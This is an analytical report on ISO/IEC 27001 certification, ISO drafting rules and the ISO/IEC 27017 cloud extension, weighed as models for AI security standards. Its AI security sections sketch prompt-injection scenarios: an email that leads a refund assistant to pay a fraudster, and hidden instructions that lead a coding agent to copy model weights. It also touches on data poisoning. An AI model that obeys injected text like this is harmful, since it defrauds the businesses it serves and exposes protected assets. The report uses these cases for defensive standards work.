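# The ISO 27001 family and ISO/IEC 42001 as a precedent for modular AI security standards

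## How ISO 27001 works, and the two security problems in AI

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It sets requirements for an information security management system (ISMS), which consists of the policies, roles, risk decisions and reviews an organisation uses to keep its information confidential, accurate and available. Any organisation can adopt the standard, and it can hire an independent auditor to certify that it meets the requirements. ISO's survey for 2022 counted more than 70,000 certificates in 150 countries.

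Over the past two decades, ISO has published additions to ISO/IEC 27001 that cover cloud services, privacy and particular industries. It has also written a separate standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, with the same clause structure. Either approach could be used to address two security problems in AI: the theft of the most capable models and the manipulation of AI products already in use. Whether to write two extensions of ISO/IEC 27001 or one merged standard depends a good deal on what ISO/IEC 27001 requires of organisations and what its certificates attest.

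### From BS 7799 to the 2022 edition

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are associations of national standards bodies. ISO (2026) explains in the foreword to ISO/IEC 27000, the overview of the ISO 27001 family, that these bodies take part in drafting through technical committees. A joint subcommittee, SC 27, handles information security. The family began as a code of good practice written by the UK's Department of Trade and Industry. BSI, the British standards body, published the code in 1995 as BS 7799 and in 1998 added a second part, which specified a management system for running the practices in the first. ISO and IEC adopted the first part in 2000 and later renumbered it ISO/IEC 27002. The second part became ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005. Revisions followed in 2013 and 2022. The 2022 edition is current, and a short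 amendment from February 2024 requires organisations to consider whether climate change is relevant to them.

The two parts still have different purposes. ISO/IEC 27001 is a requirements standard. It states what an organisation must do, and an auditor can certify the organisation against it. ISO/IEC 27002 is a guidance standard, so nobody can be certified against it. It describes 93 controls, which are measures that change a risk, such as access restriction or staff vetting, and gives the purpose of each one and advice on how to put it in place. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 lists the same 93 controls in one sentence each. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, the previous edition had 114 controls, and the 2022 revision merged 56 of them into 24 and added 11 new ones.

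### One risk through the clauses

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and an organisation that claims conformity may not exclude any of them. Clause 4 covers the organisation's context and the scope of the ISMS, clause 5 leadership, clause 6 planning, clause 7 resources, skills and documents, clause 8 operation, clause 9 checking and clause 10 improvement. The clause titles and much of the wording follow the harmonized structure, a template ISO also uses in its standards for quality, environmental and other management systems. Most of the content specific to security is in clause 6.

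A hypothetical firm of forty people runs payroll software for other businesses. Under clause 4, it identifies who has a stake in its security, mainly its customers, their employees and the data protection authority, and what each requires. It then sets the scope of its ISMS to cover the payroll service and the staff who build and run it. Under clause 5, its managing director approves a security policy and assigns responsibility for the ISMS to named people.

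Clause 6.1.2 calls for a risk assessment. The firm first has to write down its criteria, including the level of risk it will accept. ISO prescribes no method for assessing risk. Suppose the firm scores likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5, multiplies the two, and accepts any risk that scores 10 or less. It identifies the risk that someone steals an employee's password and downloads the salary records of every customer. It rates the likelihood 3 and the consequence 5. The resulting score of 15 is over the limit, so the firm has to address the risk. It makes the head of operations the risk's owner.

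Risk treatment comes next, under clause 6.1.3. The firm first decides which controls it needs. Under ISO/IEC 27001, it may design these or take them "from any source" (ISO, 2022). It chooses a second login factor for all staff and a log of every large database query. It compares its choice with Annex A only afterwards, to check that it has not overlooked any necessary controls. Annex A has a control on access rights that covers removing them as well as granting them, and the firm realises that nobody closes accounts when contractors leave. It adds that control to its list and consults ISO/IEC 27002 for advice on how to run it.

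The firm records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary, why it needs them and whether they are in place, and justifies every Annex A control it has left out. The firm lists the second login factor as necessary and in place, and the removal of old accounts as necessary but not yet in place. It excludes the Annex A control on outsourced software development because it writes all its own code. A separate treatment plan sets out how the firm will implement the controls. The head of operations estimates that with all of them running, the likelihood will fall to 2 and the score to 10, then approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

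Clause 8 requires the firm to carry out the plan and repeat the assessment as things change. Clause 9 requires an internal audit and a management review. In the audit, an impartial auditor checks whether the system meets the standard and the firm's own rules. If the auditor finds, for example, that two contractors' accounts are still open a month after the contractors left, clause 10 requires the firm to close the accounts, find out why its procedure failed and correct the cause. In the management review, senior managers consider audit findings, incidents and changes in risk, and decide whether the system needs to change, after which the cycle repeats.

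### Whose risk limit, and whose boundary

The firm set the limit of 10 itself. A competitor with an identical product could have set its limit at 15 and accepted the stolen-password risk without adding controls for it. A more cautious competitor could have set the limit at 5 and would then have had to reduce the likelihood to 1, perhaps by giving every employee a hardware key and blocking all remote access to the database. All three could meet ISO/IEC 27001. A firm can also leave a risk alone without breaching the process, since ISO (2024) lists "retaining the risk by informed choice" as a form of risk treatment in ISO/IEC 27006-1, the standard for certification bodies. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 27001, insiders and outsiders can use the standard to assess whether an organisation is able to meet "the organization's own information security requirements".

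This freedom has limits. The firm must base its assessment on realistic likelihoods and get consistent, comparable results when it repeats the assessment, so a score invented to fall below the risk threshold should not survive an audit. The security policy must also include a commitment to satisfy applicable requirements, which can come from laws and contracts. If a large customer's contract requires a second login factor, the lax competitor cannot use its own risk assessment to justify leaving it out. But that requirement comes from the customer. ISO/IEC 27001 supplies the process for identifying and tracking it, and if no customer or law requires a second factor, there is no such requirement to track.

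The organisation also chooses the scope of its ISMS, which can cover the whole company or one identified part of it. The payroll firm could have left out its marketing office. Its choice is limited, however, because clause 4.3 requires it to consider the interfaces and dependencies between its own activities and those of others. If the payroll service runs on another company's servers, the firm has to address that dependency in its risk assessment. Still, two certificates to the same standard may cover very different shares of the companies that hold them, and a reader has to check the scope line to see what each one covers.

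An ISO 27001 certificate attests that an organisation runs a managed security process, within a boundary and to a risk tolerance it has chosen, but not that its defences meet any fixed level of strength. This is sensible for most purposes, because a dentist's office and a bank should not have to buy the same security measures. It works less well when outsiders need to know that a defence will hold against a particular kind of attacker.

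### How certification works

Certification bodies, not ISO, issue certificates. Most are private companies that sell audits. An accreditation body, usually a national one, can check that a certification body is competent and impartial. The Global Accreditation Cooperation sits above the accreditation bodies, having taken over the role of the International Accreditation Forum at the start of 2026. Accreditation is voluntary for certification bodies, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. A careful buyer looks for the accreditation body's mark on a certificate because, as IsecT's commentary *ISO/IEC 27006-1* (2025) points out, anyone can issue a certificate without following the rules.

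Two standards set those rules. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the certification of management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 adds requirements specific to information security. The second standard sets minimum audit times, specifies what auditors must know, and bars a certification body from providing security reviews of the ISMS it certifies. The Hong Kong Accreditation Service's *Management System Checklist (for ISMS certification)* (2025) turns the requirements of ISO/IEC 27006-1 into a list of questions and is a convenient guide to what auditors have to do.

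The first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors study the documents: the scope, risk assessment, treatment plan and Statement of Applicability. They write a report, which the certification body reviews before deciding whether to go on. In stage 2 they examine the system in operation. According to HKAS, they have to confirm that the client follows its own policies and procedures, and that the controls it has declared as implemented are in place and "effective as a whole". They work by sampling. At the payroll firm they might pick a dozen former employees and ask to see when each account was closed. The team then recommends whether to certify the client, and people at the certification body who took no part in the audit decide.

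A certificate normally runs for three years. The general rules require a surveillance audit in each of the first two years, the first within twelve months of the certification decision, and a full recertification audit in the third. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) reproduces these rules for certification bodies in India. Surveillance audits are smaller than the first audit, but each must review the Statement of Applicability and any changes to the controls. Some certification bodies in Europe had been issuing one-year certificates so that clients would pay for the next audit before getting the next certificate. In March 2026 European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, ruled that this is not allowed because the certificate has to show the three-year cycle.

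The rules probably require auditors to look at the security itself more closely than IsecT, a consultancy, suggests. In IsecT's view, auditors check it only enough to confirm that the management system is running, and assume that an organisation with a working system is managing its risks diligently. *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification* (Watkins, 2024), written by a co-editor of the standard, explains that an annex to ISO/IEC 27006-1 goes through the Annex A controls and suggests what evidence to ask for and where to test a system directly. The auditors must also make the client demonstrate that its risk assessment is relevant and adequate. But they have no outside benchmark for how much security is enough, so they test the payroll firm's controls against the firm's own plan.

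An organisation may design all of its controls itself, so HKAS notes that it can hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate even if none of its necessary controls comes from Annex A. It still has to compare its controls with those in Annex A and justify any it left out.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate must identify its scope and the version of the Statement of Applicability behind it. The holder may not put the certification mark on a product, or suggest that the certificate covers a product or sites outside the scope. A certificate can refer to a list of controls other than Annex A, but it must then state that the organisation used the list only for comparison, to decide what to include and exclude, and that nobody assessed conformity with it. Of these rules, this one matters most for anyone who hopes to add AI controls to ISO/IEC 27001. The 2026 overview of the family likewise puts ISO/IEC 27002 and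 its sector versions for telecommunications, cloud services and energy under the heading "Candidate necessary information security controls", and the organisation decides which of these controls it needs.

IsecT also complains that printing the version of the Statement of Applicability on the certificate discourages companies from improving their controls, since each new version could require a new certificate. This is partly addressed in ISO/IEC 27006-1, under which a change that doesn't affect the controls' coverage needs no new certificate. But new threats are common in AI, and a company that adds a control to meet one may still have to go back to its certification body.

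### Weight protection and AI application security

The first of the two AI security problems is weight protection, which means keeping a model's weights from being stolen. Weights are the learned numbers that hold the model's abilities. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes a great deal of money and computing power, but the resulting weights are files that would fit on a few hard drives. Anyone who copies them and has enough hardware can run the model without an account with the developer. The developer cannot see how the thief uses the model or recall the copy, and further training can stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

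The attackers who might try to steal a model's weights include some of the most capable in the world. A criminal group might want to sell the weights or hold them for ransom. A foreign intelligence service might want them for its own government, and it can spend years on the theft, recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five security levels for protecting weights, each based on the strongest attacker it should stop. The highest is meant to stop the most capable states. Only a few organisations are responsible for this protection, namely the companies that train frontier models and the cloud and data centre operators whose machines hold the weights.

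AI application security protects AI products in use. Suppose a retailer builds an assistant on a model it rents from a developer, and lets the assistant read customers' emails and issue refunds. A fraudster sends an email containing a line that tells the model to approve a refund of 900 euros. If the model follows the instruction, the fraudster has stolen money without breaking into anything. This attack is called prompt injection. In a related attack, data poisoning, someone plants false or malicious material in the data that a model learns from or looks things up in. Application security has to protect the application's behaviour, the data it can read and the actions it can take. The retailer doesn't need to guard the model's weights, because it never holds them.

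Almost anyone can be the attacker here, including a customer, a competitor or the owner of a web page the assistant reads, because the attack may require only a way to put text in front of the system. Many thousands of organisations, from banks and hospitals to two-person software firms, share responsibility for security with the developers who supply the models. The defences differ too. The retailer might cap the refunds its assistant can approve alone, or keep it away from data it doesn't need. A frontier developer guarding weights restricts who can reach the files and how much data can leave its facilities. Doing one of these jobs well does little for the other, so a model whose weights are secure against spies may still be manipulated by the fraudster's email.

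A company can already add either problem to its ISMS as a risk with an owner and a set of controls, although none of the 93 controls in Annex A mentions model weights or prompt injection. This approach suits the retailer better than the developer. The retailer bears most of the loss from a bad refund, so the amount of risk it will accept is a reasonable guide to how much it should spend. If a developer's weights are stolen, much of the harm could fall on people who have no dealings with the developer. The definitions ISO uses tie information security risk to harm "to an organization", so a developer that counted only its own losses could follow every clause and still accept more risk than the public would. A government could correct this by setting requirements. Once written, they would enter the ISMS through clause 4, as the payroll customer's contract does.

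Scope raises a similar difficulty, because a developer could certify the service it sells to customers and leave out the research cluster where staff train the next model. Its auditors would have to ask how the two connect, but the certificate would be valid, and outsiders would learn little from it about the safety of the unreleased weights. Secrecy makes this harder still, because a client may withhold sensitive records from the auditors, and a company that defends itself against intelligence services has good reason to withhold a lot. The certification body then has to judge whether it can audit properly without those records. If it cannot, HKAS notes, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants suitable access.

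The two problems meet at frontier developers, which hold model weights and also run AI applications, including agents that write code and operate computers on the developers' own networks. An attacker who hides instructions in a document or outside code that such an agent reads might get it to copy files that no outsider could reach directly. Prompt injection, which threatens the refund budget at the retailer, is therefore also a possible route to the weights at a frontier developer.

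## ISO's rules for building one standard on another

An ISO standard on AI security, whether it covers weight protection, application security or both, would have to follow the ISO/IEC Directives, the rules for drafting and approving ISO and IEC standards. A committee could share text with ISO/IEC 27001 in two ways. It could write a standalone standard from the template that ISO/IEC 27001 also follows, so that the two have matching clauses but separate requirements and certificates. Or it could write an extension, which leaves ISO/IEC 27001 in force and sets out only what a particular group of organisations should do in addition.

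### The shared template

The template is the harmonized structure. It was part of Annex SL of the Directives for years, and many people still call it "Annex SL". In the ISO/IEC (2021) edition, it consists of clause numbers, titles, core text and definitions that every requirements standard for a management system must use. The core text has a placeholder for the subject. Clause 4.1, for example, requires an organisation to determine the issues that affect the intended results of its "XXX management system". SC 27 replaced "XXX" with "information security".

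The committee may then add its own bullet points, notes, paragraphs and whole subclauses, as long as they do not contradict the shared text or undermine its intent. Its drafts show the shared text in blue and the committee's additions in black so that reviewers can tell them apart.

iTeh Standards' *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use* contains a 2023 draft of the template, which shows what SC 27 added to ISO/IEC 27001. Clause 4.3 of the template requires an organisation to consider the issues it faces and the requirements of its interested parties when it sets its scope. In ISO/IEC 27001, SC 27 added a third item to that clause, on interfaces and dependencies. It also added the clauses on risk assessment and risk treatment, and Annex A. Two standards built on the template can therefore have nearly the same table of contents but very little security content in common.

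The template's definition of risk leaves more room for AI than ISO/IEC 27001 does. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", without specifying who suffers the effect. A committee may define a narrower kind of risk for its own subject and specify whose needs matter most. The main interested party is customers in ISO 9001, the quality standard, and workers in ISO 45001, the standard on health and safety at work. The drafting notes also list neighbours and future generations as possible interested parties. A standalone standard on weight protection could name the public as its main interested party and define risk to include harm to the public. This would only partly correct the problem of a developer that counts just its own losses because, according to the same notes, an interested party's expectations do not automatically become requirements for the organisation.

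A committee that cannot use some of the shared text may change or delete it, but only in exceptional circumstances specific to its subject. It has to explain each change in a deviation report, which it submits with the draft for ballot and again with the final text. Under the 2021 rules it also had to resolve any comments from ISO's central staff. ISO/IEC (2026), the current single edition of the rules for both organisations, makes clear that outside advisers have no power to reject a deviation and that the committee decides by consensus. A determined committee therefore has more freedom to change the shared text than the word "identical" suggests.

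ISO can still make a committee take up a new version of the template. JIPDEC (2023), a Japanese foundation that follows SC 27's work, reports that in 2021 SC 27 planned only a limited amendment to ISO/IEC 27001, to bring Annex A into line with the new list of controls in ISO/IEC 27002. ISO's Central Secretariat then instructed SC 27 to update the main clauses to the latest template as well, which led to the 2022 edition. Because the main clauses had changed, SC 27 began to consider revising two guidance standards, ISO/IEC 27003 and ISO/IEC 27004.

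### The justification study

The proposer of a new management-system standard must submit a justification study before ISO's members vote on whether to start work on it. This rule covers requirements standards, guidance standards and versions for particular sectors. Guidance on a standard that already has an approved study is exempt, so SC 27 did not need a study for ISO/IEC 27003, which explains how to implement ISO/IEC 27001.

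The 2021 version of the study had eight criteria and 30 questions. The proposer had to identify who needed the standard and who was likely to oppose it, estimate its costs for small and large organisations, and say whether it overlapped with existing work inside or outside ISO. ISO's Technical Management Board, which oversees the committees, had to approve the study, and a project without one went on hold. But proposers answer the questions themselves and may declare a question irrelevant if they give reasons, so the study's rigour depends heavily on how closely reviewers examine the answers.

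One of the eight criteria is topic coverage. A generic standard, which organisations of all kinds can use, should cover enough to "eliminate or minimize the need for sector-specific variances". Opponents of an AI extension could argue that ISO/IEC 27001 already does this, since a developer can choose its own controls for its model weights. The proposer could reply that ISO/IEC 27001 lets each developer decide how much risk to accept, and that no addition to Annex A would change this. Replying only that Annex A doesn't mention weights would be weak, because SC 27 could add a control for them to the next edition.

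A second criterion, which ISO calls exclusions, says that a management-system standard may not contain specifications for the products or services an organisation provides, methods for testing them, or "performance levels (i.e. setting of limits)". In ISO's drafting language, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, and exclusions is the only one of the eight criteria worded with "shall". A committee can therefore argue that its subject needs a sector version despite the advice on topic coverage, but it cannot argue for including performance levels.

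A management-system standard could require the retailer to test its refund assistant for prompt injection before launch, keep the results and fix the problems found. It could not prescribe which attacks to use or require the assistant to resist 99 percent of them, because the assistant is a service the retailer provides. Whether the exclusion covers weight protection is less clear, since unreleased weights on a developer's own servers are not obviously a product or service. But the exclusion applies only to management-system standards. ISO also publishes product standards and test methods, so a committee could put the attack tests and the pass mark in a separate document.

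### What changed in October 2026

The 2026 edition of the Directives came into force on 5 October and replaced several overlapping sets of rules, including ISO's own supplement. Annex SL has become Annex Q, and the drafting rules for the template have moved to Part 2 of the Directives. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, told committees that the reorganisation would not change how they develop management-system standards. That is correct for the two criteria that matter most to AI security, topic coverage and exclusions. Annex Q repeats the wording of both, and the exclusions criterion is still the only one that uses "shall".

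The rest of the list has changed. Market relevance and free trade are no longer separate entries because they now count among the usual criteria for all ISO and IEC documents. Climate impact is a new entry. A standard should help organisations determine their potential effects on the climate and ensure that they aim to reduce or avoid harmful ones in the standard's subject area. Anyone proposing an AI security standard will also have to address climate impact.

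A joint coordination group now evaluates the study, and a joint ISO/IEC task force decides on it. The committees responsible for management-system standards sit on the coordination group, so SC 27, which owns ISO/IEC 27001, should have a say on any rival AI security standard before the members vote.

Annex Q also specifies that a management system standard that sets requirements must be a full International Standard. ISO's quicker formats, such as the technical specification, can be used only for guidance. According to Rossi, a project now has 36 months to reach approval, and an International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. Approval could therefore take four years, which is a long time in AI. However, ISO and IEC have introduced a single process for adopting documents written elsewhere, provided they fill a recognised gap in a committee's programme. This could help with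 AI security, where some of the candidate texts come from outside ISO.

The policy on sector-specific standards is the most useful part of Annex Q for choosing between an extension and a standalone standard. Sector-specific standards must build on the generic standard "without altering, duplicating, or contradicting its requirements". The committee has to show that there is a market for the new standard, avoid unnecessary overlap and set up a liaison with the committee that owns the generic one. A committee that wants its own full set of clauses therefore can't present the result as a sector version of ISO/IEC 27001 and has to justify it as a new standard in its own right. The privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701 began as an extension and later became a standalone standard.

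The definitions in Annex Q seem to put the two AI subjects in different categories. A generic standard suits many economic sectors and organisations of every size, while a sector-specific standard serves a particular "economic or business sector". Application security looks generic, and weight protection looks much more sector-specific because it concerns so few companies. Neither definition is precise enough to settle the matter, and a committee could argue for either type of standard in both cases. But a single standard for both subjects would have to fit one definition, which would be awkward.

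### ISO/IEC 27009: add, refine, interpret

SC 27 used to have more detailed rules for extensions in ISO/IEC 27009, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2020), which first appeared in 2016. It was intended for standards writers, not organisations seeking certification. It defined a sector as a "domain, application area or market", which is broad enough to include both AI subjects.

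ISO/IEC 27009 allowed an extension to add requirements to those in ISO/IEC 27001, refine existing ones by supplementing or adapting them, or interpret them by explaining what they meant in the sector. An extension could not remove or invalidate any existing requirement, and any requirement it left alone applied unchanged. Every extension had to state that it was "NOT a new management system standard independent of ISO/IEC 27001".

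The example of an addition concerns clause 5.2, where a sector can add its own requirements for the security policy to the existing ones. The two examples of refinement concern clauses 6.1.3 and 7.2. An extension that contains extra controls has to refine clause 6.1.3 so that organisations include those controls in the comparison with Annex A and in the Statement of Applicability. Clause 7.2 leaves open how to determine whether staff are competent, so a sector with a set method can specify it there.

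An extension on weight protection could have used all of these. It might have required every developer's security policy to state who may copy the weights (clause 5.2), prescribed an examination for staff who handle them (7.2), and added a list of weight-specific controls, such as a cap on how much data can leave the research cluster (6.1.3).

These measures would not have been equally binding. The developer would have had to compare its own controls with the new list as well as with Annex A, but it could still have rejected the data cap by giving a reason in its Statement of Applicability. It could not have opted out of the policy requirement, because clauses 4 to 10 allow no exclusions. Drafters could make the data cap mandatory for every developer that claims conformity by writing it as a requirement instead of a control, but they would have to word it so that it does not break the ban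 on performance levels. ISO's cloud extension, ISO/IEC 27017, adds controls and guidance.

The rules for ISO/IEC 27002 were stricter. An extension could change the advice under a control but not the control itself. If a sector needed a control that contradicted an existing one, the committee had to write a new control and leave the old one in place. In AI, this could plausibly have happened with backups. ISO/IEC 27002 has a control that calls for backup copies of information, but a committee on weight protection might want as few copies of the weights as possible, so it would have had to write a separate control restricting copies. The developer would then have listed that control as necessary and explained in its Statement of Applicability why it did not back up its weights in the ordinary way.

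This is clumsy, but it lets auditors and customers rely on a numbered control meaning the same thing in every sector. ISO/IEC 27009 also allowed each control to contain "should" only once, so that there was no doubt about what an organisation had included or left out. It advised committees to look for the smallest change that would work, such as adding guidance to an existing control instead of creating a new one.

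### Why ISO withdrew it

ISO and IEC withdrew ISO/IEC 27009 on 3 May 2023, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, ISS's *ISO/IEC 27009:2020* (2020). A second entry, ISS's *ISO/IEC PWI 27009*, shows that they abandoned the planned revision on the same day. Neither entry gives a reason.

According to JIPDEC, the convenor of the responsible working group proposed withdrawing ISO/IEC 27009 at a meeting in April 2023 and gave at least two reasons. Those writing other ISO standards did not have to use it, and CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, had concerns about the definition of "sector-specific". Nobody particularly objected. CASCO's comments also affected ISO/IEC 27006-1, the standard for certification bodies. SC 27 had begun revising it partly to create common rules for certification against sector versions of ISO/IEC 27001, but removed the definition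 of a sector-specific standard after CASCO commented on the draft.

JIPDEC does not explain what CASCO disliked about the definition, but one difficulty is that ISO/IEC 27009 counted any application area as a sector, whereas the Directives at the time referred to an economic or business sector. AI application security is an application area but not clearly an economic or business sector. A committee that drafted it as a sector version of ISO/IEC 27001 could expect the same question about whether it is a sector.

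Existing extensions stayed in force, and committees went on revising them without ISO/IEC 27009. In June 2024 JIPDEC (2024) listed a new telecommunications version at the final draft stage and new energy and cloud versions at earlier stages. The main principle has survived in Annex Q, which also prohibits a sector version from contradicting the generic standard. Annex Q may be stricter, because it rules out "altering" a requirement. A committee that reworded clause 6.1.3 to bring in a second list of controls might break that rule, and would be safer adding a separate requirement with the same effect. Annex Q does not cover controls that conflict with ISO/IEC 27002. The old solution is still good, and an AI committee could adopt it voluntarily.

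### How a change reaches other standards

The two ways of sharing text also differ in how quickly a change gets from one standard to the next. In September 2021 ISO's members signed the London Declaration, a commitment to use standards against climate change. The Technical Management Board later asked the coordination group to propose a change to the template. The proposal added a sentence to clause 4.1, under which an organisation "shall determine whether climate change is a relevant issue", and a note to clause 4.2 that interested parties can have requirements related to climate change.

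ISO put the draft to a vote of all its members between March and June 2023, using the same procedure as for a draft International Standard. Safety Center's *Climate change* reports that the board agreed to the change on 19 September. According to a letter from ISO posted by Bolivia's standards body, IBNORCA (2024), the board asked ISO's central staff to publish the amendments automatically, and they issued 31 at once on 23 February 2024, free of charge. DQS's *Important amendmend to 31 Annex SL management system standards* lists the amended standards, which include ISO/IEC 27001 and standards on food safety and bribery. New standards must contain the same two statements, as IAF (2024) explained to certification bodies.

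So a single vote changed 31 standards in less than a year. The change requires very little of certified organisations. The payroll firm has to consider whether, for example, flooding could put its service out of action, and it may conclude that climate change isn't relevant to it. The wording has to be about this general to suit both a food producer and a software company. ISO could use the same method to make every certified organisation, including the retailer with the refund assistant, consider whether AI is a relevant issue. But wording this general could not specify how a developer should protect model weights.

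Changes to more specific content spread much more slowly. When SC 27 revised the controls in ISO/IEC 27002, it had to update the standards that relied on them. JIPDEC describes a three-stage plan that put ISO/IEC 27001 and the cloud extension first, the energy extension second, and two guidance standards third. The new ISO/IEC 27002 came out in February 2022 and ISO/IEC 27001 followed in October, but in June 2024 the cloud extension was still a committee draft, with later rounds of voting to come. Until an extension is updated, its users have to match its controls to a list that has since been renumbered and merged. An AI extension that followed the control list as closely would face the same delay each time SC 27 revised ISO/IEC 27002, in addition to any changes that new attacks made necessary.

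## Cloud services: ISO/IEC 27017 adds controls but no certificate

ISO/IEC 27017, which covers cloud services, is the lightest kind of extension. It adds guidance and a few controls to ISO/IEC 27002 without changing the requirements of ISO/IEC 27001. A company that rents software or computing power relies on its supplier for part of its security, and a general list of controls doesn't specify which of the two is responsible for which controls. A retailer that rents an AI model is in much the same position.

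### Two editions

SC 27 wrote the first edition with ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union. ITU-T published the same text as Recommendation X.1631. ISO (2026) dates the first edition to 30 November 2015 and the second to 27 July 2026. The first edition was based on the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27002. According to Cloudaware's *ISO/IEC 27017:2026* (2026), a guide from a vendor of cloud management software, Google describes the first edition as guidance on 37 of ISO/IEC 27002's controls plus seven new ones for the cloud.

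Work on the second edition began in 2022, the year the new ISO/IEC 27002 came out. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27017*, a page by the consultancy IsecT, lists the collaborators as SC 27, ISO's cloud subcommittee SC 38, ITU-T and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that runs its own assurance scheme. ITU's *Recommendation X.1631* (2025) shows its version in force from December 2025, but ISO's members only started voting on their final draft in April 2026. By the time ISO published the second edition, the cloud extension had been tied to a superseded list of controls for almost four and a half years.

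ISO/IEC call the new edition a "horizontal document" and explain that it serves as a common foundation for cloud security. The 2025 draft did not have this label. The label may be useful to anyone drafting a text on AI application security, which is hard to describe as an economic or business sector. Cloud computing isn't a sector either, but SC 27 still extended ISO/IEC 27002 for it.

### Advice in two columns

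The main clauses follow the order of ISO/IEC 27002. Where a general control already works for cloud services, the final draft refers to it. Segregation of duties, for example, needs no cloud version, and the section on all 14 physical controls is little more than a page long. Where the cloud makes a difference, a table gives advice for the customer on the left and for the provider on the right, or the same advice for both.

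Suppose the payroll firm moves its database to a cloud provider. Under control 5.1, on security policies, the customer's column contains advice to write a separate policy on cloud use that fits the level of risk the firm has chosen to accept. The policy should account for the fact that the provider may have access to the salary records, that some of the firm's own administrators will have special privileges, and that the provider may store data in other countries, even temporarily. The provider's column covers the rules for running the service, including how to isolate customers from one another, when staff may see customers' data, and how to tell customers about changes and breaches.

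In the final draft, these rules concern the customers' information and business processes, not the provider's own. Their purpose in ISO/IEC's 2025 draft was to support the provider's security policy, but the committee changed this to the security of the customer. Under ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation can assess risk by counting only its own losses, which is a weakness for AI. But an extension can evidently advise one organisation to protect another's interests, so a text on model weights could advise developers to consider harm to the public.

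The final draft also covers controls that the provider has set in advance and the customer cannot change, in which case the customer may need controls of its own. The retailer with the refund assistant is in this position because it cannot retrain the model it rents.

ISO/IEC 27017 also covers private clouds, with adjustments for the relationships between a company's departments. A frontier developer could therefore treat the team that runs its computing cluster as the provider and its research teams as the customers. The developer would then at least have to write down which team controls access to the weights.

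### The four cloud controls

The second edition of ISO/IEC 27017 adds four controls to the 93 in ISO/IEC 27002 and continues that standard's numbering. The 2025 draft put the cloud controls in an annex, but the final draft places them directly after the general controls in clauses 5 and 8.

Control 5.38, on shared roles and responsibilities, requires the customer and provider to allocate their security tasks clearly and document the result, according to Cloudaware. For the payroll database, the provider might patch the software and provide activity logs, while the firm decides who can log in, which logs to switch on and how long to keep backups. Cloudaware recommends a separate table for each service, since a managed database leaves the customer with fewer tasks than a rented server. Without a table, each side may assume that the other is testing the backups.

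Control 5.39 extends this to cloud service partners, which are companies that support the customer or the provider, such as a systems integrator or an outside security firm. If the payroll firm hires a contractor to administer its cloud account, the two should agree on what the contractor may do, what evidence of its work it will supply and whom it will call in an incident. A provider that relies on a reseller to set up customers' accounts would need a similar agreement.

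Control 8.35 concerns segregation in virtual computing environments, where many customers share the same physical machines. The provider has to isolate customers from each other and protect its own platform from all of them. Segregation also depends on the payroll firm. If it sets up its accounts and networks carelessly, an intruder in its test system could reach the live salary records, however well the provider isolates its customers.

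The last control, 8.36, covers detecting and preventing unauthorised use of cloud services. ISO27001security considers it mainly a concern for customers. An employee of the payroll firm might sign up for a file-sharing service and upload salary records to it without telling anyone. A policy against this is of little use unless the firm can find out that the account exists. The provider could help by showing the firm which accounts its employees have opened with company email addresses. Companies whose staff paste confidential documents into AI chatbots have the same problem.

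Two of the first edition's seven cloud controls continue under similar names, as 5.38 and 8.35. The other five covered returning the customer's assets when a contract ends, configuring virtual machines securely, administrators' procedures, monitoring, and keeping the security of virtual and physical networks consistent. Cloudaware reports that the new edition handles several of the old topics through the corresponding controls in ISO/IEC 27002. Three of them most obviously fit under the general controls on return of assets (5.11), configuration management (8.9) and monitoring (8.16). Controls 8.9 and 8.16 were new in 2022, as was 5.23, a general control on using cloud services.

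As cloud computing became common, many of the controls that had once needed an extension moved into the general list. Controls against prompt injection could well move there too, because most organisations will soon use AI products. Controls on frontier model weights are less likely to, because very few organisations hold such weights.

### What a certificate can mention

ISO/IEC 27017 contains guidance, not the requirements a certification body needs to certify against. Cloudaware reports that SC 27's 2026 journal advises certification bodies not to issue separate certificates for it or for ISO/IEC 27018, a similar extension on personal data in public clouds. Some national schemes may treat ISO/IEC 27017 differently. According to ISO27001security, ISO has no plans for a standard that sets security requirements for cloud providers.

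A provider can still mention ISO/IEC 27017 on its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Clause 8.2.3 of ISO/IEC 27006-1 governs such references, and the 2024 edition refined that clause (IAF, 2024).

A cloud provider must compare its chosen controls with Annex A, and could then compare them with ISO/IEC 27017. If it found that it had overlooked the risk of one customer breaking into another's virtual machine, it could adopt control 8.35 and list it in its Statement of Applicability as necessary and in place. Its certificate could then mention that it had used ISO/IEC 27017 for comparison, but would also have to state that nobody had assessed its conformity with that standard.

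The audit covers more than that disclaimer suggests. Once the provider has declared control 8.35 to be in place, auditors have to treat it like any other declared control, so they may well examine how the provider separates its customers. They don't judge whether the provider has followed the advice in ISO/IEC 27017 or whether that separation would stop a skilled attacker. The certificate doesn't list the cloud controls the audit covered, so a customer who wants to know them has to ask for the Statement of Applicability.

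Providers' own descriptions can be less careful. Salesforce's *ISO/IEC 27017:2015 Certificate* (2026) is a download page for a document of that name, which a buyer could easily take for proof of a separate test. Salesforce's *ISO Statement of Applicability (EN)* (2026) shows that the company uses one Statement of Applicability for ISO 27001, ISO 27017, ISO 27018 and several other schemes, as one would expect if a single ISO 27001 audit covered the cloud controls. Cloudaware found that on 18 August 2026 the compliance pages of Amazon, Microsoft and Google still referred to the 2015 edition, which ISO had already withdrawn.

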